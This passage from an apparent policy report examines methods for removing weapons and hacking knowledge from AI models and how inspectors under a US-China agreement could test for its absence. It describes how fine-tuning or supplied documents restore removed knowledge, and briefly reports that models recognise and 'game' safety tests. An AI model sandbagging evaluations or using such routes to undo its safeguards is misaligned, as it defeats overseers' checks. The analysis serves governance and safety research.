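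## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a model?

A promise to remove weapons capabilities from every model is useful only if developers can keep it, and at present they can do so only partly. Researchers have trained small models that know much less about a chosen subject, such as virology or medicine, and remain nearly as good at everything else. But someone with suitable documents can teach such a model what it missed. The models tested are also tiny by 2026 standards. The largest in the main filtering studies has 6.9 billion weights, whereas Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

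### Safeguards that leave the knowledge in place

To train a model to refuse, a developer collects dangerous requests, pairs each one with a refusal and fine-tunes the finished model on the pairs. A refusal then becomes the most probable continuation of such a request. This changes little of what the model learned about toxins in its original training, so a cleverly worded request or a little more fine-tuning can bring the answers back. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude from earlier research that it is extremely hard to remove a capability once a model has it.

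Filters leave the model unchanged and rely on a classifier, usually a smaller model that reads the conversation. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for nuclear weapons that it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile. In preliminary tests, it was about 96% accurate at telling worrying conversations about nuclear matters from harmless ones. Anthropic needed the agency's help because a private company doesn't know which details are sensitive, and the government can't simply hand over a list. A developer who wanted to keep those details out of the training text would need the same kind of help, so the collaboration is a precedent for removal.

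### Unlearning

In 2024 Li and colleagues published WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that many later studies use to measure dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote the questions to be harmless but close to dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random should score about 25%. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, so a model may score above 25% without knowing the subject.

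Li and colleagues published an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), alongside the test. Each layer of a network turns the text into a long list of numbers, which the next layer uses. RMU fine-tunes the finished model to push these numbers towards a random pattern when the text is dangerous, so that later layers get no useful information, and to keep them as they were when the text is harmless. An older method, gradient ascent, reverses normal training on the dangerous text by adjusting the weights to make the correct next word less probable.

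Methods of this kind can lower a model's score on dangerous questions almost to the level of guessing, but further training quickly restores it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used RMU to suppress knowledge of biology in a small model they had trained on 3.7 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of Wikipedia. Training it further on only 13 million tokens of biology brought it back to where it would have been without RMU.

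O'Brien and colleagues tested a related technique called circuit breaking and found that it stopped working even after they fine-tuned the model on encyclopaedia text unrelated to biology. That text could not have supplied the dangerous knowledge, so the technique had apparently blocked access to the knowledge rather than removed it. A state that promised to remove dangerous knowledge and relied on unlearning would in practice be offering another safeguard.

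### Filtering the training data

Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. The developer decides what counts as dangerous, builds a classifier to recognise it, discards all training data that scores above a threshold, and trains a new model on the rest. Filtering can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, so an agreement based on it would cover only models whose training began after developers had adopted the method.

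In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several ways of identifying documents with dangerous CBRN material, then trained pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. With the best filter, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy. Tests of general knowledge, prose and programming showed no significant loss.

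This is a modest effect on a model that knew little to begin with, and Chen and colleagues did not test how much of the lost knowledge further training would restore. Their experiment also showed that it is hard to judge a filter in advance. A large model working from written instructions sorted sample documents better than any other method, but when the researchers added it as a second check on the real training text, the resulting model's CBRN score rose slightly. They suspect that the AI-written samples were too unlike real documents.

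O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering much more rigorously. They trained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens per model. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, or 8.4% of the main collection. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed some of the rejected documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

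The filtered models did no better than chance on questions where they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of text on closely related biology. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best protections that developers can add after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the knowledge, whereas it did restore some in models protected by circuit breaking. This is probably the best evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and that it wasn't just suppressed.

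The team also tried training models on false biology, on the theory that false information would be harder to fix than missing information. It didn't work, and the false documents often raised the models' scores.

Later work by Rathi and Radford filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. If a gardening document contains two sentences on disease, a developer who filters by document must keep both sentences or lose the whole text. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show any real weapons capability, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to keep biology. In the most thorough version, software replaced each medical token with a blank marker. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were dropped instead, the equivalent figure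 was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, and when asked about health it produced statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

A developer would still want a model trained without dangerous knowledge to decline dangerous questions rather than make up answers. Rathi and Radford found that a model trained with token filtering learned to refuse health questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered one, even though the filtering had removed that subject from its training data. The model trained with whole documents removed did badly, refusing harmless questions nearly as often as health questions.

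The studies disagree about how much better filtering is than unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage. Rathi and Radford found that undoing whole-document filtering took only 1.5 times as much retraining as undoing RMU, an unlearning method, while undoing token filtering took 13 times as much. The two teams removed different subjects from their models and measured recovery differently, so a treaty could not rely on any of these ratios.

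A method published in November 2026 combines filtering with the backwards training described above. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then took one backwards step on some of them after every 50 ordinary training steps. Their largest model, with about a billion weights, needed 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have after filtering alone. That was still only about two million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the model's original training text. On medical exam questions, its lead over a token-filtered model had disappeared by the end of the longest test.

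### Confining the knowledge to parts that can be deleted

Filters miss some dangerous material, and they leave the developer with no version of the model that has the knowledge vaccine researchers need. These problems have led AI researchers to propose letting the model learn the material but controlling where in the network it is stored.

Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of each layer before training starts. When the model trains on a document labelled as dangerous, only the reserved part changes. When it trains on a document labelled as harmless, the software switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Documents with no clear label train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

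The method's main benefit is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled documents on the same subject mostly change that part too. Shilov and colleagues showed this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, then deleting the part reserved for Spanish. They deliberately left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. Afterwards, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from one million tokens, whereas a filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million.

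The confinement method also removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took training on 92 million tokens of biology text, seven times as many as after removal with RMU. A strict filter on the training data did equally well, but only by also discarding every article on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Confinement preserved more knowledge of those subjects but used about 5% more computing power.

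Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. They gave a network separate add-on modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language, and could switch each one on or off after training. One training run produced the equivalent of five separately filtered models, and this result held for models with up to 5 billion weights. Labels still matter a lot. When the researchers labelled only half the data, a model with the modules switched off was as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Filtering was less effective, leaving a model as good at those subjects as an ordinary one 85% of the way through.

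Such modules would make a defence exemption much easier to grant, because a developer could give the public model to everyone and the modules to a few approved laboratories. But the modules could be stolen. A module is far smaller than the model it belongs to, and anyone who has both can restore the capability immediately. A treaty's definition of "model" would therefore have to cover add-on files of this kind.

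Both methods have to be in place from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models that have already been trained. The layers of such a model contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues copy the experts that the router picks most for dangerous text relative to ordinary text. They then continue training so that dangerous text changes only the copies and ordinary text changes only the originals, and delete the copies. Finally, they apply a light round of RMU to suppress the dangerous knowledge that remains.

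They tested this on three open-weight models that developers use. In a 35-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series, removing the new experts lowered the biology score on WMDP by 48.4 percentage points and changed general knowledge scores by less than three points. After the clean-up, the biology score was 32.4%, compared with 83.2% for the original model. A further 250 million tokens of standard training raised it to 42.8%, whereas with the best of nine unlearning methods the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

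This result is the most relevant to an agreement soon, since it concerns large existing models and comes from a Chinese laboratory. It is probably a little weaker than it looks. In Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer puts the dangerous experts back for the further training and cuts them out again afterwards, which keeps new dangerous knowledge out of the rest of the network. Somebody who had downloaded the public version would not have those experts to put back. The further training was also ordinary training, not an attempt to restore the removed knowledge of biology.

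### Biological design models

Developers of biological design tools already filter their training data. Many of these tools are open-weight, so filters on conversations would not help. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes from all domains of life, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

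In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how well filtering works by training protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. They tested the models on filling in missing parts of proteins, predicting the effects of mutations and identifying which parts of a folded protein touch. The larger models trained without viral proteins were clearly worse at all three tasks for viral proteins, and about as good as the unfiltered models for other proteins. Going from the smallest size to the largest improved predictions about viral mutations only 36% as much in the filtered models as in the unfiltered ones.

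Most of the loss, though, came from one family, the retroviruses, and for some other families the predictions about mutations got hardly any worse. The measures also concern viral proteins in general, and no accepted test links them to danger.

Restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. This requires the missing sequences, but most of them are public. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but these tools are usually small. Maiwald and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training Evo 2 on the excluded genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities.

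Maiwald and colleagues do find it encouraging that the models had to be trained on a viral family to perform well on it, and learned little about it from other families. Controlling access to the most dangerous sequences might therefore achieve more than controlling the models. An agreement between states would then set shared rules on who may download certain pathogen data, which is closer to existing biosecurity practice than any rules on model weights.

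### What legitimate science would lose

None of the methods cleanly separates dangerous biology from other knowledge. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing biology articles also made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. When Glarou and Jaggi removed medicine from their largest model, its knowledge of biology declined about a third as much as its knowledge of medicine with filtering alone, and about a seventh as much with the backwards steps added. Chen and colleagues found that an aggressive CBRN filter damaged chemistry and biology most, although the damage was too small to detect at the threshold they chose.

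Some of this comes from poor classifiers and should shrink as classifiers improve. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous documents, fewer than half of the documents it flags are hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues consider this a solvable engineering problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by experts from many countries, lists high costs, filtering errors and lower-quality training data among the difficulties of filtering at full scale.

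The rest comes from dual use and will not shrink. Roland and colleagues concede that there may be no way to separate harmful from useful knowledge where the two overlap heavily.

The published figures probably understate what scientists would lose. They come mostly from school and university exam questions, or from how well a model predicts the text of scientific papers, and the models tested were too small to do research. A frontier model might do as well on exams as before but fail to answer the questions virologists use it for. Most of the experiments remove biology, medicine or some harmless substitute, and very few look at chemistry specifically. A filter for chemical weapons would have to separate information about weapons from information about pesticides, medicines and industrial processes.

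Offering a public model without the capability and a restricted model with it would spare approved researchers most of the loss. The loss would fall mainly on scientists who cannot easily get approval, such as those in small laboratories, in poorer countries or early in their careers. Under the strongest promise, both groups would bear the loss.

### Supplying the knowledge again

Someone can give a filtered model the missing information in a document, without retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with a thousand questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly without the summaries but, like the unfiltered models, did well when given the relevant one. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail even with the text supplied, so the two techniques complement each other. However, no combination they tested withstood someone who both fine-tuned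 the model and gave it documents.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less than it seems to, because a person can also find any document that a search tool can find, so the model adds little. This seems reasonable for a beginner with a single question, but less convincing for a specialist with hundreds of papers to read, since a filtered model can still save that person time. Agents make the weakness more serious, because a model that searches the literature and runs design tools by itself needs less knowledge from training.

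Fine-tuning takes more skill than pasting in a document but restores the knowledge more completely. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing for even the 300 million tokens of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 today. Good training text is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP and its accompanying documents, which are deliberately harmless, cost more than $200,000 to put together, and that a dangerous collection would take rarer expertise.

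If the obstacle to restoring removed knowledge is getting the data, removal should last longest where the data is secret or scattered, as with nuclear weapons design, and shortest where it is in a public database, as with most viral sequences. It should also stop an amateur far more often than a government. A state with a weapons programme has the documents and the engineers, and could secretly fine-tune any model it held, including its own. Removal would therefore help least between two states that suspect each other's laboratories, which is where the strongest promise is supposed to help most. It could still help a lot against terrorists, particularly when the developer keeps the model on its own servers.

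### Kimi K3.1 Pro and what a model can work out for itself

A strong model may not need the dangerous text if it can reach the same conclusions from general science. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this among the unsolved questions about filtering, and cites research in which language models pieced together general knowledge from hints scattered through their training data. Rathi and Radford recall an early case in which OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional phrases in the English pages it was trained on.

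The small-model experiments offer some reassurance on this point. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering left a wider gap as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suggest this is because much of what a small model knows about virology is just how English sentences work, which it can learn from any text. A larger model, they suggest, also learns facts about viruses, which it can get only from text about viruses. But these studies mainly measure how well a model predicts specialised text. They hardly test whether a model can work out something it has never read, and models this small reason badly.

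The nearest thing to a test on a frontier model comes from Moonshot, though it concerns hacking rather than CBRN weapons. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it calls its most capable open-weight model, and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

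The new model scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor, and removing the cyberattack material cut that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. That doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, which would be a real nuisance to an attacker. Still, the version that had not seen the material was far better at hacking than its predecessor, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, presumably from Moonshot making the model better at programming and at long tasks in general.

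How relevant this case is to biology depends on what Moonshot removed. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model uses the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, Moonshot probably left the material out of only that later training, and the base model had already learned about computer security from the open internet. The case would then show that removing dangerous material late does not stop a model with that background from improving, but it would leave open what filtering from the start could do.

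Hacking is also the hardest subject to remove. It is a branch of programming, which every developer wants its models to do well, and a model can learn it by trial and error on a computer, where each attempt can be checked within seconds. A model cannot learn to grow a virus that way. Biology also contains many facts that do not follow from general principles, such as which mutation has which effect, and a model that was not trained on them cannot easily deduce them. Chemistry is probably somewhere in between, because more of it can be worked out from general rules about how molecules react. A filter can remove little about nuclear weapons, because the secret details should not be in the training text anyway. On this reasoning, removal looks most promising for biology, where demand for it is also greatest, but nobody has shown that it works there in a model as capable as Kimi.

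OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in summer 2025, by reusing a CBRN filter from an earlier model (Fortune, 2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* mentions research that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, but adds that precise comparisons are difficult because developers seldom publish how much they filtered.

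A proper test would need two frontier models, identical except that one was trained without the dangerous material, and scientists to work with both. Universities and charities can't afford the second training run. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could afford such work but keep their training methods secret, partly for competitive reasons and partly because they worry about copyright. Two governments that were serious about removal could pay for the experiment, or require it, before making any commitments.

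## Can tests show that a model lacks a capability?

If a developer says it has removed the dangerous knowledge from a model, an inspector can disprove this by getting one competent answer to a dangerous question. Poor answers don't prove the developer right, however many the inspector collects, because the inspector might have asked badly, stopped too early or missed a topic. Testers can show at most that people with a certain amount of skill, time and computing power tried to get dangerous help from the model and failed.

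### Question sets

The cheapest test is a list of questions with known answers. WMDP, which several of the removal studies used, contains nearly 4,000 harmless questions that stand in for dangerous ones. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that models rarely refuse such questions, so a low score reflects ignorance rather than unwillingness to answer. Counting how often a model refuses dangerous requests is not a substitute for this kind of test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites research in which a model's refusals poorly predicted the risk of the protein sequences it generated.

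Multiple-choice tests are much easier than real work, so they are better at showing that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. A model that can't recognise the right answer among four options is unlikely to come up with it unaided, but one that can may still be useless in a laboratory.

A short test can still mislead by chance. Suppose a model answers 54 of 200 four-choice questions correctly, or 27%, where guessing would give 25% on average. The standard error is the square root of 0.27 × 0.73 / 200, or about 3.1 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, from 21% to 33%. The result is therefore consistent with pure guessing, but also with a model that can answer a tenth of the questions and guesses the rest, which would score 32.5% on average. That tenth could be the part that matters for a weapon. An inspector would need about 1,900 questions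 to tell 27% from 25%.

Adding questions to a test does not help if they are the wrong ones. According to the government technology site ExecutiveGov, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on all similar questions, and warns that the two can differ. An agreement would be about the second, because a terrorist would not be limited to the questions inspectors had tested.

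Question sets no longer rule out much capability in the strongest ordinary models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. By 2025 the best models were beating the biology experts' score by about 60%, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. An inspector checking whether dangerous knowledge had been removed from such a model would be looking for a gap in otherwise broad scientific knowledge. Testing harmless related subjects as well would help. If the model does well on plant genetics but no better than chance on dangerous virology, the gap is probably real, whereas poor results on both may mean that the inspector tested it badly.

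### Graded tasks and repeated attempts

Longer tasks are closer to what a weapon-maker would need. UK AISI asks models to write complete laboratory protocols for dual-use procedures and marks them out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. AI graders do the marking, and the institute has had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory to check the marks. Models first produced feasible protocols in late 2024.

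Passing a protocol-writing task is strong evidence that a model has the capability, but failing is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because a protocol can fail when it is missing a single component that a trained user would have supplied. On multiple-choice tests, failing is the stronger evidence, so an inspector would want to use both kinds of test.

Results also vary from one attempt to the next, so the number of attempts matters. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if all 300 of an inspector's attempts fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%. More generally, the upper bound after *n* attempts with no successes is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. This bound applies only to the methods the inspector tried. The 300 failures are little evidence of how often the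 model would succeed if it were asked differently or given better tools.

Even a 1% success rate may be too high. Someone who can make 100 attempts at that rate has a 63% chance of at least one success, although in biology they might need a laboratory to find out which attempt succeeded. UK AISI normally runs each task ten times, which is reasonable for following trends but far too few to prove that a capability is absent, since ten failures out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

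In July 2026, testers examined the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was one in ten, testers who stopped after five attempts would have had a 59% chance of seeing only failures.

### Trials with people

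Only a trial with human participants measures uplift directly. UK AISI ran one in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this result would mean that 54% of the AI group did.

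That is a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues found in Boston, where participants had to do the laboratory work and AI made no clear difference. The simplest explanation is that models help more with writing instructions than with carrying them out, although the two trials also used different people, tasks and models. UK AISI reports that novices in its own laboratory studies have completed hard tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Keener or more able participants may have used it more, so this doesn't show that the model caused their success.

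Such trials need many participants to show that a model lacks a capability. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group, over four times as many as in the eight-week Boston trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6% to 12%. Developers release new models every few months, so a treaty that required a trial of this size before each release would in practice slow releases down.

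The US government is trying to improve the method. On 24 November its testing centre, part of NIST, published draft guidance on measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until 22 February. (SI, for super intelligence, is the centre's new term for AI.)

### Fine-tuning the model and looking inside it

An inspector who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, as in the removal studies, and see how much training it takes to bring the knowledge back. That amount is a better measure of removal than the model's score before fine-tuning.

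Fine-tuning also allows a treaty to set a measurable limit. A state could promise that a model will stay below a given score after fine-tuning on, say, 300 million tokens of related text, rather than promise that the model lacks a capability. Because this test would make the model more dangerous, the inspector would have to use harmless stand-in text or do the work somewhere secure.

The last kind of test examines the model's internal workings. In 2024 Anthropic researchers broke down the activity of one of the company's models, Claude 3 Sonnet, into millions of recurring patterns called features, each of which tends to appear with a particular subject. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists features for biological weapons, for steps in building a nuclear weapon and for modifying viruses to spread more easily.

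Finding a weapons feature shows that the model recognises the subject, but not that it can help, since a model also needs to recognise a dangerous request in order to refuse it. Finding no such feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a finer search might find one. Most of the weapons features the researchers list come from a search for 34 million features, not from a coarser search for one million. For now, internal inspection seems most useful for suggesting which questions to ask.

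### How hard the testers try

All these results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. UK AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools they gave a leading model for hacking tasks. With no change to its weights, the model's success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it needed to generate only about 13% as much text to reach a 25% success rate. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changed which tasks they could solve and how fast the field seemed to be progressing.

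The institute concedes that it may be underestimating what models can do, because it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't use as much computing power as it could, and doesn't always build special tools for each one. A determined state programme would do all three. A developer or a model may also hold back on a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models now recognise tests nearly as often as American ones.

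Test results also go out of date because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's capabilities after its release. UK AISI found that, on a standard programming test, the newest models with basic tools had historically done worse than the previous generation with the best tools outsiders had built. An agreement would need a safety margin for such improvements or a rule that developers test again later, though retesting would do little good if the weights were already public.

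A state has a reason not to try too hard when testing its own companies' models, and to try very hard and count doubtful successes when testing a rival's. The treaty would therefore have to specify the testing method in some detail, including the testers' skills, time, tools and fine-tuning budget. One starting point could be UK AISI's published template for arguing that a model is unable to do something, which uses hacking as its example. But the details would be hard to settle. UK AISI cites a finding from earlier international exercises that small changes in method can greatly alter the results, and NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

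### Questions that neither side wants to show

Tests for weapons capabilities are themselves sensitive, unlike the measuring instruments that inspectors can show the other side under most arms agreements. A good question about producing a pathogen, together with its marking scheme, contains part of the method. A good question about nuclear weapons design reveals what the country that wrote it knows and which details it considers important. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks for this reason. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Nuclear Security Administration and the US national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024, in a Top Secret environment. The United States seems unlikely to let a Chinese inspector observe such tests.

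Testers also need to keep the questions secret from the developer. Before an inspection, a developer who knows the questions could remove those answers from the model and leave the rest of its knowledge in place, making the score too low. In other testing, the usual worry is that a model has seen the questions before and scores too high.

The developer also has a secret to protect, because the model's weights are very expensive to produce and a rival could use them immediately. Governments have refused inspections to protect less valuable secrets. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, who compare five security agreements in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), note that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect companies' proprietary information. The convention still has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union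 secretly violated it until defectors exposed the programme.

Their account of START I, the American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, is more encouraging. The treaty let each side station inspectors at certain sites around the clock, where they checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold a treaty-limited item. They could tell whether a missile was leaving without needing its blueprints. The equivalent for AI would be a test that reveals only whether a model passed.

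### Secure testing

In the simplest arrangement, one side brings the model to a secure facility and the other brings the questions. The test runs on isolated computers, and only an agreed result leaves the building. The American tests of models' nuclear capabilities show that this can work between a government and a company in the same country. Rivals would suspect each other of tampering with the computers, so they would probably have to choose and guard them jointly.

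Hardware can help protect both sides' secrets during a test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial in which outsiders tested a Google model without seeing its weights, and Google did not see their questions. Google put the weights, and the testers put their questions, into an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the computer's owner can't read. The hardware issues a cryptographic certificate identifying the software it is running, so before handing anything over, each side can check that the enclave will do only what they agreed.

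Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, in turn, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI used unpublished questions from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a pilot of the idea that OpenMined ran with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024, using only public material, including OpenAI's old GPT-2 model. The US testing centre signed an agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to study such methods, and NIST's *Announcement* (2026) lists national security among the reasons for keeping test material confidential.

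The 2026 trial is progress because both sides had something to protect, but it is still some way short of what the United States and China would need. The enclave was on Google's own cloud, so a Chinese tester using the same setup would have to trust an American company's machines with China's secret questions. The testers also ran prepared questions. Weeks of expert probing and fine-tuning would be much harder to arrange inside an enclave, and without that work, a model's failure on a test is not good evidence that it lacks the capability.

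A purely mathematical alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing why. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* explains that a developer could use one to show that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, while keeping the weights secret. The proof verifies only the score, so any weakness in the test remains. The review adds that this method cannot prove that a model has no hazardous capabilities, and that it still takes substantial computation for large biological models.

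A neutral tester could hold both sides' secrets. Singapore is a plausible candidate, because its institute took part in the Google trial and its digital regulator, IMDA, lists China's Concordia AI and Japan's AI Safety Institute among its partners in a 2026 testing exercise. Neutral testing might work for biology, where expertise is widespread, but it looks like a bad idea for nuclear weapons, because the neutral country would have to learn the secrets that the agreement is meant to contain.

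Each side could instead test the other's models with its own secret questions, which avoids sharing them with a third party. But if the United States announced that a Chinese model had answered a classified question correctly, it could not publish the evidence, and China could not check the claim. The tester could deposit a sealed copy of the questions beforehand and show a few of the less sensitive ones to a third party in a dispute, but there may be no nuclear questions that are safe to show and would still be good evidence of a dangerous capability. Access to the models is also a problem. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers say proper safety assessment requires access to the systems, and that people in Washington can easily take this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology.

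Letting each state test models with its own questions on jointly controlled hardware seems the most promising approach, at least for biology and chemistry. It protects the weights and the questions, and a state that distrusts another state's testing can do its own.

### What government testers have done

UK AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The two agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

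American developers cooperate voluntarily with government testing. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US centre, CAISI, had been evaluating its models for more than a year, including on chemical and biological capabilities (statement reprinted in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety*, 2025). CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI also gave UK AISI versions of its models without guardrails. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

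Governments can test open-weight models without permission. NIST lists evaluations of several Chinese ones, most recently GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. These evaluations mostly show how far the models trail American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the gap at about eight months. NIST says the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, software, science and mathematics. The joint British and American test of its successor, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), concentrated on hacking. Neither reported on weapons. The two governments may have tested for weapons capabilities in secret, but secret results do little to build a shared testing method.

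The American centre may also be too weak for the job now. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026), although the draft guidance on uplift came out about two weeks later. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. A rival would have little reason to accept findings from a tester that might be taking political instructions, and Washington would object to a Chinese tester on the same grounds.

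China has no direct equivalent. Asia Society describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as a network of existing institutions that does no testing itself, though several members do. One of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI. Developers of large public models must also pass security assessments before the internet regulator clears their services. An official Chinese framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse among the risks of AI and grades risks by severity. Chinese testers seem to lack a working relationship with the country's biosecurity and security agencies, which would let them test models under classified conditions as American testers do.

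American and Chinese testers have had little contact, and Asia Society says American officials have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same public tests of mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge on Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that anyone can download. According to NIST, their experts met every week to compare how their testing choices affected the scores. American and Chinese testers could begin with a similar exercise, using harmless biology questions and an open-weight model, without either side revealing secrets.

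## How could a state check training and find undeclared models?

Even if American and Chinese testers agreed on a method and one country's model passed, the other government would still want to know whether customers are getting that same model, whether the developer filtered the training data as it said, and whether somebody in the country keeps another copy that can do what the tested one cannot. Existing tools could check fairly well which model customers are getting, but nobody has a good way to check for other copies.

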